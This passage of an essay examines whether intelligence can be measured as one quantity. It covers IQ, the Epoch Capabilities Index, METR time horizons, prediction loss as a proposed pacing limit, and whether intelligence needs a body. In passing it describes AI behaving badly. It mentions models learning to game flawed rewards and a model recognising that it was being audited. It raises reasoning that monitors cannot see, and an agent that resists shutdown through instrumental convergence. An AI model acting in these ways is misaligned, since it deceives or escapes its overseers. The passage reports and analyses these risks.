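*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that largeness might mean height, volume, weight or a more complicated formula. Because there are infinitely many such measures, the parody argues, "human-level largeness" has no meaning, and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.

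A cargo ship is nevertheless larger than a person, because it is larger on every measure anyone would use. A comparison can therefore be meaningful even when there are many ways to measure. The joke does not establish whether future AI will resemble the ship or a lamp post, which is taller than a person but much thinner.

Ed Felten of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy makes the same reply in his post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Felten answers that playing centre field in baseball also takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league centre fielder is still much better at it than he is because they are better at each of these skills.

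Suppose three AI systems, Ash, Birch and Cedar, take tests in proving theorems, forecasting events and negotiating. The first three columns of figures show their results in per cent. The last two show overall scores under two weightings, each of which counts one test for 60 per cent of the total and the other two for 20 per cent each.

| | Proofs | Forecasts | Negotiation | Overall, mostly proofs | Overall, mostly forecasts |
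|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 80 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| Birch | 80 | 20 | 50 | 62 | 38 |
| Cedar | 30 | 70 | 60 | 44 | 60 |

Birch beats Cedar if proofs matter most and loses if forecasts do, so which is more intelligent depends on the weights someone chooses. Ash dominates both, so it is more intelligent than either under any weighting that gives each test some value. For example, it leads Birch by 10 points on proofs, 60 on forecasts and 20 on negotiation, and multiplying these leads by positive weights and adding them up always gives a positive number.

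Many everyday concepts work this way. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of democracy, which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties, independent courts and more. Some pairs of countries are hard to rank, but it can still be meaningful to call one country more democratic than another.

In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare combining dimensions with combining people's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no voting rule can always turn individual rankings into a complete and consistent collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single voter decides everything. The theorem also applies to intelligence, with tasks as the voters and AI systems as the options, at least where people know only which system does better at each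 task. One way out is to accept an incomplete ranking. The dominance rule, for example, ranks one system above another only when the lower one is not better at any task.

### How much the reply rescues

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to exceed humans in "virtually all" domains of interest, which is slightly weaker than dominance. A single exception breaks strict dominance, because someone could give that one task nearly all the weight and rank humans higher. In practice the exception may matter little. Suppose a machine leads humans by 10 points on 99 tasks and trails them by 10 points on one. Humans come out ahead only if that one task counts for more than the other 99 together.

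"More intelligent than humans" has a usable meaning because ordinary comparisons allow for exceptions of this kind. People call humans more intelligent than bats, although bats are better at interpreting sonar. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar point in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They answer "No", but add that there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

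The claim "a thousand times more intelligent" requires a ratio, which depends on how the tasks are weighted. Ash's overall score is about 1.4 times Birch's if proofs count most and 2.1 times if forecasts do. Other weights give any ratio between 1.125 and 4. Even on the proofs alone, Ash has 1.125 times as many successes as Birch but half as many failures, and the idea of intelligence doesn't determine which ratio to use.

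Different dimensions may also call for different types of scale, a difficulty that is the main subject of *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*. A researcher can count proofs, but might only be able to rank negotiators by who usually gets the better of whom. An average of a count and a rank has no clear meaning. The "millionfold" enhancement of intelligence that Kurzweil's publisher advertises has this problem, whereas a millionfold increase in calculations per second would not.

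The claim that intelligence grows exponentially fails for a related reason. Suppose that each year's AI system dominates the one before. This gives the systems the clear order that Chilson and Schwitzgebel said exponential growth requires, but order alone isn't enough. One researcher could score four successive systems 1, 2, 4 and 8 and report exponential growth. Another could score them 0, 1, 2 and 3 and report steady growth. Both sets of scores put the systems in the right order, and dominance gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

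Bostrom's own model of an intelligence explosion has this gap. He sets the rate at which intelligence grows equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", meaning the system's resistance to improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

If effort (O) rises in proportion to intelligence (I) and recalcitrance (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But Benthall (2015) points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. If intelligence were measured by the logarithm of I, the same machine's history would show linear growth. Defenders of the argument can avoid this problem by measuring something with natural units, such as the time a machine needs to design its successor. They would then have evidence of an explosion in that quantity, but would need a further argument about its consequences.

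Dominance also depends on a list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so the rule can rank agents only after someone has excluded most environments. Bostrom's definition excludes them by counting only "domains of interest". This leaves out abilities such as detecting electric fields in water, which some fish can do and people can't.

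Whether a machine counts as "more intelligent than humans" depends on how finely the list divides tasks as well as on which tasks it includes. Splitting a task into narrower ones can remove dominance, although listing the same task twice changes only an average. For example, a system that forecasts better than people overall might be worse than them at forecasting local elections, so it would not dominate on a list with a separate entry for local elections.

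### Naming the abilities instead

Benthall proposes replacing the vague word "intelligence" with the specific tasks an argument depends on. He argues that the only tasks that matter for an intelligence explosion are those involved in increasing intelligence. The question is then how hard it is for a machine to improve at each of these tasks, which statistics and computer science can help answer.

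He works through prediction, because a machine that is improving itself has to predict what its changes will do, and because hacking and manipulating people also depend partly on prediction. His ideal predictor learns from data in the same way as the predictive half of AIXI. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
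- It can start from better initial probabilities, but Benthall says it has no intelligent way to choose these without data.
- It can get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

He concludes that a machine could not improve its predictions explosively just by rewriting its own program. It would also need more hardware and better data, which may become harder to find as it advances. In Bostrom's equation, if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate.

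Benthall's method is better than his conclusion. A perfect calculation is an upper limit, but he doesn't show that any real system is near it, and a machine far below it could still improve a great deal. A machine could also use past data to choose better starting assumptions for new problems. And many writers who expect an explosion assume that machines will help to design chips and run experiments, a possibility his argument leaves open. But because he names a task and says what would limit progress on it, readers can check each step, which they can't do with a claim about intelligence in general.

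The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith takes a similar approach in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which defends the view that advanced AI could be very dangerous. He uses "intelligence" as a label for a loose group of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, not for optimisation power or the ability to achieve objectives in general. He says that "very little will rest on the term", and that readers who dislike it may substitute the list of abilities. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks it can still be compared, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though the quality of a house has many dimensions too.

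The main argument of Carlsmith's report uses a narrower condition, which he calls "advanced capability". An AI system meets it by outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. The system needn't be superintelligent, or even an AGI. It could be bad at poetry, for example, so showing that intelligence has no overall score would not refute the argument. Carlsmith admits that the condition is imprecise, and that which tasks give power can change with technology and society.

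Treating intelligence as a list of separate abilities answers the conceptual objection to arguments about risk, but it adds steps to the case for superintelligence. Someone who believes in a single general quantity can argue that a machine which becomes much better at AI research has more of that quantity, and will therefore be better at strategy and persuasion too. If the abilities are separate, that argument needs evidence that they rise together in machines, as psychologists have found test scores tend to do in people. The claim that there is no nearby ceiling must also be defended for each ability, because the limit for hacking may be very different from the limit for persuasion.

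## Measuring intelligence: tests, indices and prediction loss

Researchers can check whether abilities rise together by giving many tests to many subjects. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century, and the best-known index of AI capability works similarly.

### The general factor in people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Gregory Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, that this holds even for tests as different as reaction time and general knowledge. People who were good with words might instead have been bad with numbers, if practice with one had come at the expense of practice with the other.

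Psychologists summarise the pattern with a "general factor", or g. Charles Spearman, who introduced the method in 1904, assumed that each test score depends partly on one quantity shared by all the tests and partly on influences specific to that test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with the shared quantity. If nothing else links two tests, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

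Suppose vocabulary scores correlate at 0.56 with puzzle scores and at 0.48 with arithmetic scores, and puzzle and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.42. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for arithmetic reproduce all three figures (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and so on). Three tests are too few to check the idea, because three loadings can usually fit three correlations. With ten tests, ten loadings have to fit 45 correlations. Psychologists then estimate a person's g as a weighted sum of the scores, giving more weight to tests with higher loadings.

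The fit is good but not perfect, since verbal tests, for example, correlate with each other more than g alone predicts. IQ, the number derived from such tests, is also a fairly good predictor of academic achievement, job performance and lower rates of accidental death. This doesn't prove that the brain contains a single thing that g measures. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed more than a century ago that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities, some of them shared between tests. Because g describes differences between people, it also leaves out any ability that everyone has to the same degree.

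To calculate an IQ in the classical way, a tester ranks a person's total score against the population, converts the rank to a position on a bell curve, and labels the average 100 and each standard deviation 15 points. An IQ of 150 is therefore a measure of rarity, and about one person in 2,300 scores that high or higher. It does not mean that the person is 50 per cent smarter than average, because the labels are a convention. If the average were 500 and the standard deviation 100, the same person would score 833, or 67 per cent more than average. If the average were 0, the percentage could not be calculated.

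Temperature in degrees Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. But Celsius is an interval scale: one degree is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. IQ lacks this property. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test designers fit the scores to a bell curve. Nobody has shown that the two differences in ability are the same size.

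### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Lewis reports a similar pattern in AI models, where those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. This is part of the evidence that abilities rise together in machines, but it is weaker than it looks because today's leading models resemble one another in design and training, and newer models have often had more of everything that improves performance. Lewis also argues that the human and machine factors are only loosely related. If models took IQ tests, or people took AI benchmarks, a single number would summarise the results much less well.

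The research organisation Epoch AI uses the pattern to build its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark can follow AI progress for long, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100 per cent on the easy ones. The index combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, although the typical model has taken only a minority of the tests. It relies on this formula:

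score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units.
- α is the benchmark's slope. A steep benchmark turns a small difference in capability into a large difference in score.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

On a benchmark with difficulty 5 and slope 1, a model with capability 7 is 2 units above the difficulty, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88 per cent. A model with capability 4 is 1 unit below, so its expected score is 27 per cent. If the slope were 2, the expected scores would be 98 and 12 per cent.

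Epoch runs the calculation in reverse, using a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. As with IQ, the units are a convention. Epoch first rated OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7 and, after changing the scale, at 150.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by the researcher Vladimir Ivanov, cites Epoch's estimate that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, on which its strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 and an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only in their public configuration.

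### Why one graph is straight and another is exponential

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and the next version, Opus 4.6, reached 719 minutes. METR at first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate of about 3.5 months for models released from 2024 on. METR's November 2026 estimate was about 3.6 months, according to the German news site KIberblick in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

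A graph of the ECI therefore rises in something close to a straight line, while a graph of time horizons curves steeply upwards. One suggests steady improvement and the other an explosion. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with differently marked axes. METR estimates the time horizon with a formula of the same form as Epoch's:

chance of success = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes people and h is the model's time horizon. The logarithm of the horizon takes the place of capability, and the logarithm of the task's length takes the place of difficulty. When log h rises by equal steps, h itself multiplies. Lewis finds that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. Four imaginary models might look like this:

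| Model | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 1 hour |
| Second | 56% | 2 hours |
| Third | 62% | 4 hours |
| Fourth | 68% | 8 hours |

A researcher who plots the middle column gets a straight line, and one who plots the last column gets an exponential curve.

Defenders of the exponential can point out that METR timed the tasks independently, and that its results need not have shown better models completing exponentially longer tasks. Lewis suggests that this pattern arises because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder relative to that person's ability. A mathematics student might answer an exam question in minutes that would take an outsider weeks with the textbooks, yet few would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. Studies of human response times support this explanation, since ability and difficulty seem to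 have multiplicative effects on the time needed. METR's own software engineers were also about ten times faster than its outside testers at tasks taken from METR's code, so the measured length of a task depends on who is timed.

Treating the time horizon as a direct measure of capability also has strange consequences. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes that all earlier work on computing had achieved. On METR's stricter measure, which requires success 80 per cent of the time, the step was still 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. Lewis admits that this argument appeals to intuition, and that intuitions about ability may be logarithmic, as human hearing roughly is. The figures are compatible with either scale. But anyone who accepts an exponential scale for machines has to accept it for people too, and exceptional humans would then be many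 times more able than ordinary ones. A machine a hundred times better than the average physicist might still be far from discovering general relativity with the knowledge of 1915.

Both graphs became steeper in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to write out their working before they answer. Lewis thinks the tests may have produced some of the change, so the agreement between the graphs may be weaker evidence that AI progress accelerated than it looks. Benchmarks released from 2024 on concentrate on the new models' strengths, which are mathematics, coding and reasoning in several steps, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks. The choice of tasks may also have affected METR's graph, which bends at a score of about 25 per cent, roughly where the tasks change from very short software actions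 to longer work.

Scores on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, rose at a constant rate, without the acceleration seen on other measures. Lewis thinks this fits the view that the acceleration is an artefact, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope and no join to another benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* suggests instead that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. In that case the acceleration is real but confined to the kinds of task that developers train for. The existing data fit both explanations.

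### Which claims survive

Lewis concludes that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Epoch's logistic curve imposes the spacing between models, much as the bell curve imposes the spacing between IQ scores. Another S-shaped curve can fit the scores equally well and space the models differently, though in practice the choice of curve changes only the details. A larger problem is that Epoch's formula assumes the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data support only a ranking of the models.

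The most promising way to get real units is to measure the odds of success, as chess ratings do. A model that answers half the questions on a test correctly has odds of 1 to 1. One that answers a third correctly has odds of 1 to 2, so the first has twice the odds. If every benchmark had the same slope, this ratio would be the same on all of them. But twice the odds of answering questions on a mathematics test need not mean twice the mathematical ability. Similarly, today's best chess programs never lose to people, partly because they don't make the clear mistakes that lose games. Their odds against people are therefore infinite, even if there is a finite limit on how well anyone can play chess.

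Despite these problems, a model that beats another across many benchmarks is probably better at whatever the benchmarks test, even if nobody can say by how much. Claims about the measured quantity can also be sound. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is a fact about METR's tasks. But such results don't justify treating the number as an amount of capability, as people do when they claim that AI is "twice as capable" as last year, that its capability grows exponentially, or that one release was a larger leap than another. Sceptics who say that progress has slowed need an interval scale as much as people who say it has exploded.

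Lewis doesn't rule out such a scale. People could rank things as hotter or colder long before thermodynamics gave temperature a proper scale, and a future theory might do the same for intelligence.

### Prediction loss as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring a system's intelligence by how well it predicts text it has not seen. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data.

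The computer scientist Sebastian Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, repeats this for every token and averages the results. If the model gave the last three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the values would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average 0.92. This average is the prediction loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.5, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

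OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It took the measurements after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. KIberblick lists the main values with the abilities that Pachocki connects to them:

| Prediction loss | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
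| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| below 0.8 | recent models | large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | further abilities that Pachocki expects to change the field |

GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has reached 0.732. Perplexity, which expresses loss as a number of equally likely tokens, fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the unreleased model. Pachocki says that once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single thread of the company's internal chat. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research from 2027.

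Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Benchmarks are poorly suited to setting these limits because models soon reach the top score. Loss has been a consistent measure since GPT-3.5, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

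The published values also suggest that loss has begun to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, partly because OpenAI measured loss on code and recent models have trained more heavily on code. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Ivanov found that in open-weight models, which anyone can download, losses on code, web pages and other text correlate strongly, which weakens the objection about code.

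Loss has natural units, so "seven times as fast" is meaningful. But the claim is about predicting code, and inferring capability from it is as uncertain as inferring capability from benchmarks. Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which has a true zero and equal units and correlates weakly with g, though nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast makes a person twice as intelligent. Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after models had shown those abilities, and does not know which ones will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss values.

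### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), welcoming OpenAI's figures and publishing Anthropic's own. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. It stayed there until early 2025 and then dropped to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's because each company measures loss on its own data.

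Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Prediction loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
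| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in capability but hardly at all in loss. GPT-4.5 predicts better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit set between their losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Loss ranks these two models in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem than the lack of equal intervals. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart, and that OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining.

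Pachocki concedes that written step-by-step reasoning greatly raises ability without lowering loss. The two positions are compatible if loss measures the quality of the raw material and later training determines how much of it a model can use. Kaplan thinks the computing power used in training is a worse guide than loss, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, a threshold that American laws use to identify the most advanced models.

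Kaplan also expects companies to distort the measure once it becomes a limit. A developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product by changing how training winds down, adding other training goals or leaving the model slightly unfamiliar with the format of the test data. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would hardly hurt sales. By contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it to lower its score on a capability index.

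A limit on loss could also lead companies to use smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and a flaw in the rewards for even one can teach a model to pursue high scores by illegitimate means. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training together, Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, behaved best. Its misbehaviour score was 2.67, compared with 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it.

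The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published an assessment two days before Kaplan's. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never produces the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test data makes its loss infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler cases might have no clear answer. For example, it would be hard to tell whether a company that trained its models to predict several tokens at once was evading the rule.

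Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, as part of a wider agreement. They think pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more intelligent systems despite the limit. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so progress could jump if the limit were lifted or broken.

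Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave unaffected. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's ECI from its loss after pretraining and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight models gained overall. Ivanov doesn't assume that the leading companies' models behave in the same way, but if they do, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress. This estimate is measured in ECI points, however, which may not be equal in size.

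### Does loss have a floor?

Loss cannot fall below zero, and a model would reach zero only if it gave every correct token a probability of 1. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would reach zero in about five years, so the decline has to slow.

The lowest achievable loss is above zero, because text contains things that nobody could predict from what came before. Suppose a document records fair coin tosses, with half its tokens giving the results and the other half determined by the format. The best possible predictor gives each result a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and has no loss on the rest. Its average loss is 0.35, which greater intelligence can't reduce. In real code, arbitrary names and stray comments are unpredictable in the same way.

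Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's data. The recent fall in loss from 0.761 to 0.732 would have removed about a quarter of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor were at 0.65, but only 6 per cent if it were at 0.30. Close to the floor, small improvements in loss could correspond to large jumps in ability. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about where the floor lies, because they want to slow AI development now regardless.

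A floor on prediction loss would be a limit on how predictable a body of text is. It would not show that intelligence stops near the human level, because perfect prediction could require abilities far beyond those of the people who wrote the text. For example, a page might give a very large number followed by its prime factors. The writer could easily have chosen the primes and multiplied them, but a predictor would have to factor the number, which can be extremely hard. Models could also keep improving after their loss stopped falling, as OpenAI's did between GPT-4o and o3.

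A large gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss would be equally weak evidence that intelligence could rise much further. Much of that gap might come from details such as programmers' naming and spacing habits, and a model could learn to predict these without becoming noticeably better at science or strategy.

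## Can intelligence be separated from a body?

Language models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's have no living bodies. They learned mainly from text, and the same model can run in several data centres at once. If they have any intelligence, then intelligence doesn't seem to require a body. Some critics answer that these systems only borrow the intelligence of the living people who wrote the text. Others think the very idea of "intelligent software" is confused.

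### The case for separation

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam defended it in 1967, partly by pointing out how much nervous systems differ. An octopus's brain is very unlike a human's, yet most people believe an octopus can feel pain. If it can, pain is a role that different kinds of tissue can fill, not just a particular kind of activity in human nerve cells, and perhaps silicon could fill it too. Philosophers call this idea multiple realisability, and writers on AI usually call it substrate independence.

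Computers are the clearest example. Two computers with no components in common can run the same chess program, and if they search the same positions, they will choose the same moves. A patient person could work through the program with pencil and paper and get the same moves. Turing showed in 1936 that one general-purpose machine can carry out any procedure that another computing machine can, given enough time and memory.

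Extending this from chess to the whole mind requires the further assumption that whatever the brain contributes to behaviour is also a pattern another system could reproduce. Chalmers argues for this assumption from the possibility of simulating a brain. The optimisation view does not require full functionalism, however, because it concerns only performance. Many people who doubt that a program could feel pain accept that one can play chess. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore count against the optimisation view only if competence depends on consciousness.

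The player with pencil and paper would run out of time in every game, because the hardware determines how long the program takes to choose a move. Most situations outside chess have deadlines too. So even in the best example of separating intelligence from a body, performance depends partly on the physical system.

### Three theses about bodies

"Embodiment" means a mind's dependence on a body, but writers use the word for at least three theses of very different strength:

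- **The hardware thesis:** a mind has to run on some physical system, which affects what it can do.
- **The interaction thesis:** a mind needs sensors to gather information about the world and effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on it.
- **The living-body thesis:** a mind needs a living body that evolution produced and that has to keep itself alive.

Defenders of the optimisation view can accept the hardware thesis, since a program needs a machine to run it. They can also accept the interaction thesis, because Legg and Hutter's definition already gives every agent actions and observations. The open question is how rich an agent's contact with the world has to be. A language model that exchanges text with its users has some contact, but much less than a robot with cameras and hands.

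If the living-body thesis were true of competence, intelligence could not be separated from a body. Engineers can supply chips, cameras and motors, but they can't give a machine an evolutionary past.

### Bruiger's argument from life

Bruiger defends the living-body thesis. He thinks embodiment requires not only physical parts but also ancestors that natural selection shaped in particular surroundings, among other living things. A robot has no such ancestors, so in his view it isn't embodied at all.

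A living cell makes most of the molecules it consists of, repairs itself and eventually makes another cell. Bruiger calls such a system autopoietic, or self-producing, because its main product is itself. He calls machines allopoietic because they produce something else, for the benefit of their makers. A car factory makes cars, and when one of its robot arms breaks, somebody has to fix it.

On this account, values come from the need to stay alive. When someone touches a hot stove, a reflex pulls the hand away. If the heat has damaged the skin, the pain continues and the person protects the hand while it heals. People care about such damage because creatures that didn't care left fewer descendants. Bruiger thinks social and ethical values also depend on the needs of a biological and social organism. A machine that doesn't maintain itself has nothing comparable at stake, so he concludes that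 its apparent goals are really those of its programmers.

Bruiger also doubts that engineers could get around this by copying a brain. A model aeroplane can fly because it follows the same design as the full-sized aircraft. But nobody designed the brain, so engineers have only their own models of it, and no one can prove that a model of a natural object is complete. This is a good reason to doubt that a simulation would be perfect, but he accepts that the important question is whether an imperfect one would be good enough.

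### Competence and goals of one's own

Engineers may not need to copy the brain. Bruiger notes that an aeroplane flies, but not as a bird does. Airliners fly faster than any bird, though they have no feathers, do not get hungry and did not evolve. Likewise, a chess program beats the world champion even though it has nothing at stake in the game.

This suggests that the argument from life is mostly about autonomy, or acting on one's own goals, rather than competence. Bruiger's own warnings fit this reading. He fears that machines able to improve and copy themselves could take over the world without becoming conscious, and he expects that their "thinking" could run at the speed of electricity. He would have no reason to fear this if he believed that only living things could be highly competent.

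Bruiger still leaves open the possibility that competence depends on autonomy. He says it is unclear whether an AI could be generally intelligent without being conscious, or at least autonomous and embodied. He also calls the idea of AGI self-contradictory, because its developers want a tool that stays under their control but also want it to work without supervision and in ways that people can't follow. He suspects that only a fully autonomous system could work that way. If wide competence requires autonomy, and autonomy requires a living body, then no machine could be widely competent.

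The first step of that argument is plausible for some situations. In unfamiliar circumstances an agent has to decide what matters before it can solve anything, and an organism always has some basis for deciding because it has to survive. But an assigned goal can also provide one. The models in METR's tests finish software tasks that take skilled people hours. To reach a goal that someone else chose, they make many decisions that nobody specified.

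Assigned goals can produce behaviour that looks like an instinct to survive. Genewein and colleagues describe "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same useful sub-goals. An agent told to run a factory has a reason to resist being switched off, even if it didn't evolve and doesn't mind being off, because it can't run the factory once it is off.

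The claim that a machine's goals are simply its programmers' goals is also weaker for neural networks than for older software. Programmers wrote older software's rules line by line, but developers train a neural network and then have to investigate what it has learned. Bruiger acknowledges this and puts neural networks in an ambiguous zone between tools and tool-users. He thinks a program might one day have its own intentions, quite different from its programmer's.

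### Bennett and computational dualism

A different objection accepts that machines can be intelligent but denies that software can. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, compares AI researchers with Descartes, who thought that mind and body were separate substances connected by the pineal gland in the brain. In what Bennett calls "computational dualism", software takes the place of the mind, hardware takes the place of the body, and the interpreter that connects them is whatever turns the program into behaviour.

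He writes the relationship as a chain of functions:

performance = f₃(f₂(f₁))

- f₁ is the software.
- f₂ is the interpreter.
- f₃ is the rest of reality, in which the system pursues its goals.

Suppose a program outputs 1 in a certain situation. One robot's controller turns left when it receives a 1 and another's turns right, so the same program takes the first robot to the door and the second into the wall. Nobody can say how good the program (f₁) is without knowing the controller (f₂). Bennett therefore regards any claim about the best possible software, taken alone, as subjective. His main example is the claim that AIXI is optimal, which holds only relative to a chosen reference machine.

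Bennett is right that performance belongs to a whole system. This supports the hardware thesis but has little effect on the practical claim about superintelligence, which is also about whole systems. A company that builds a model knows which chips will run it and tests the two together. The model might fail on some other machine, just as a human brain would do badly if someone rewired its nerves to the wrong muscles. That makes no difference to the practical claim if the model and its chips together outperform people.

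### Bennett's upper bound

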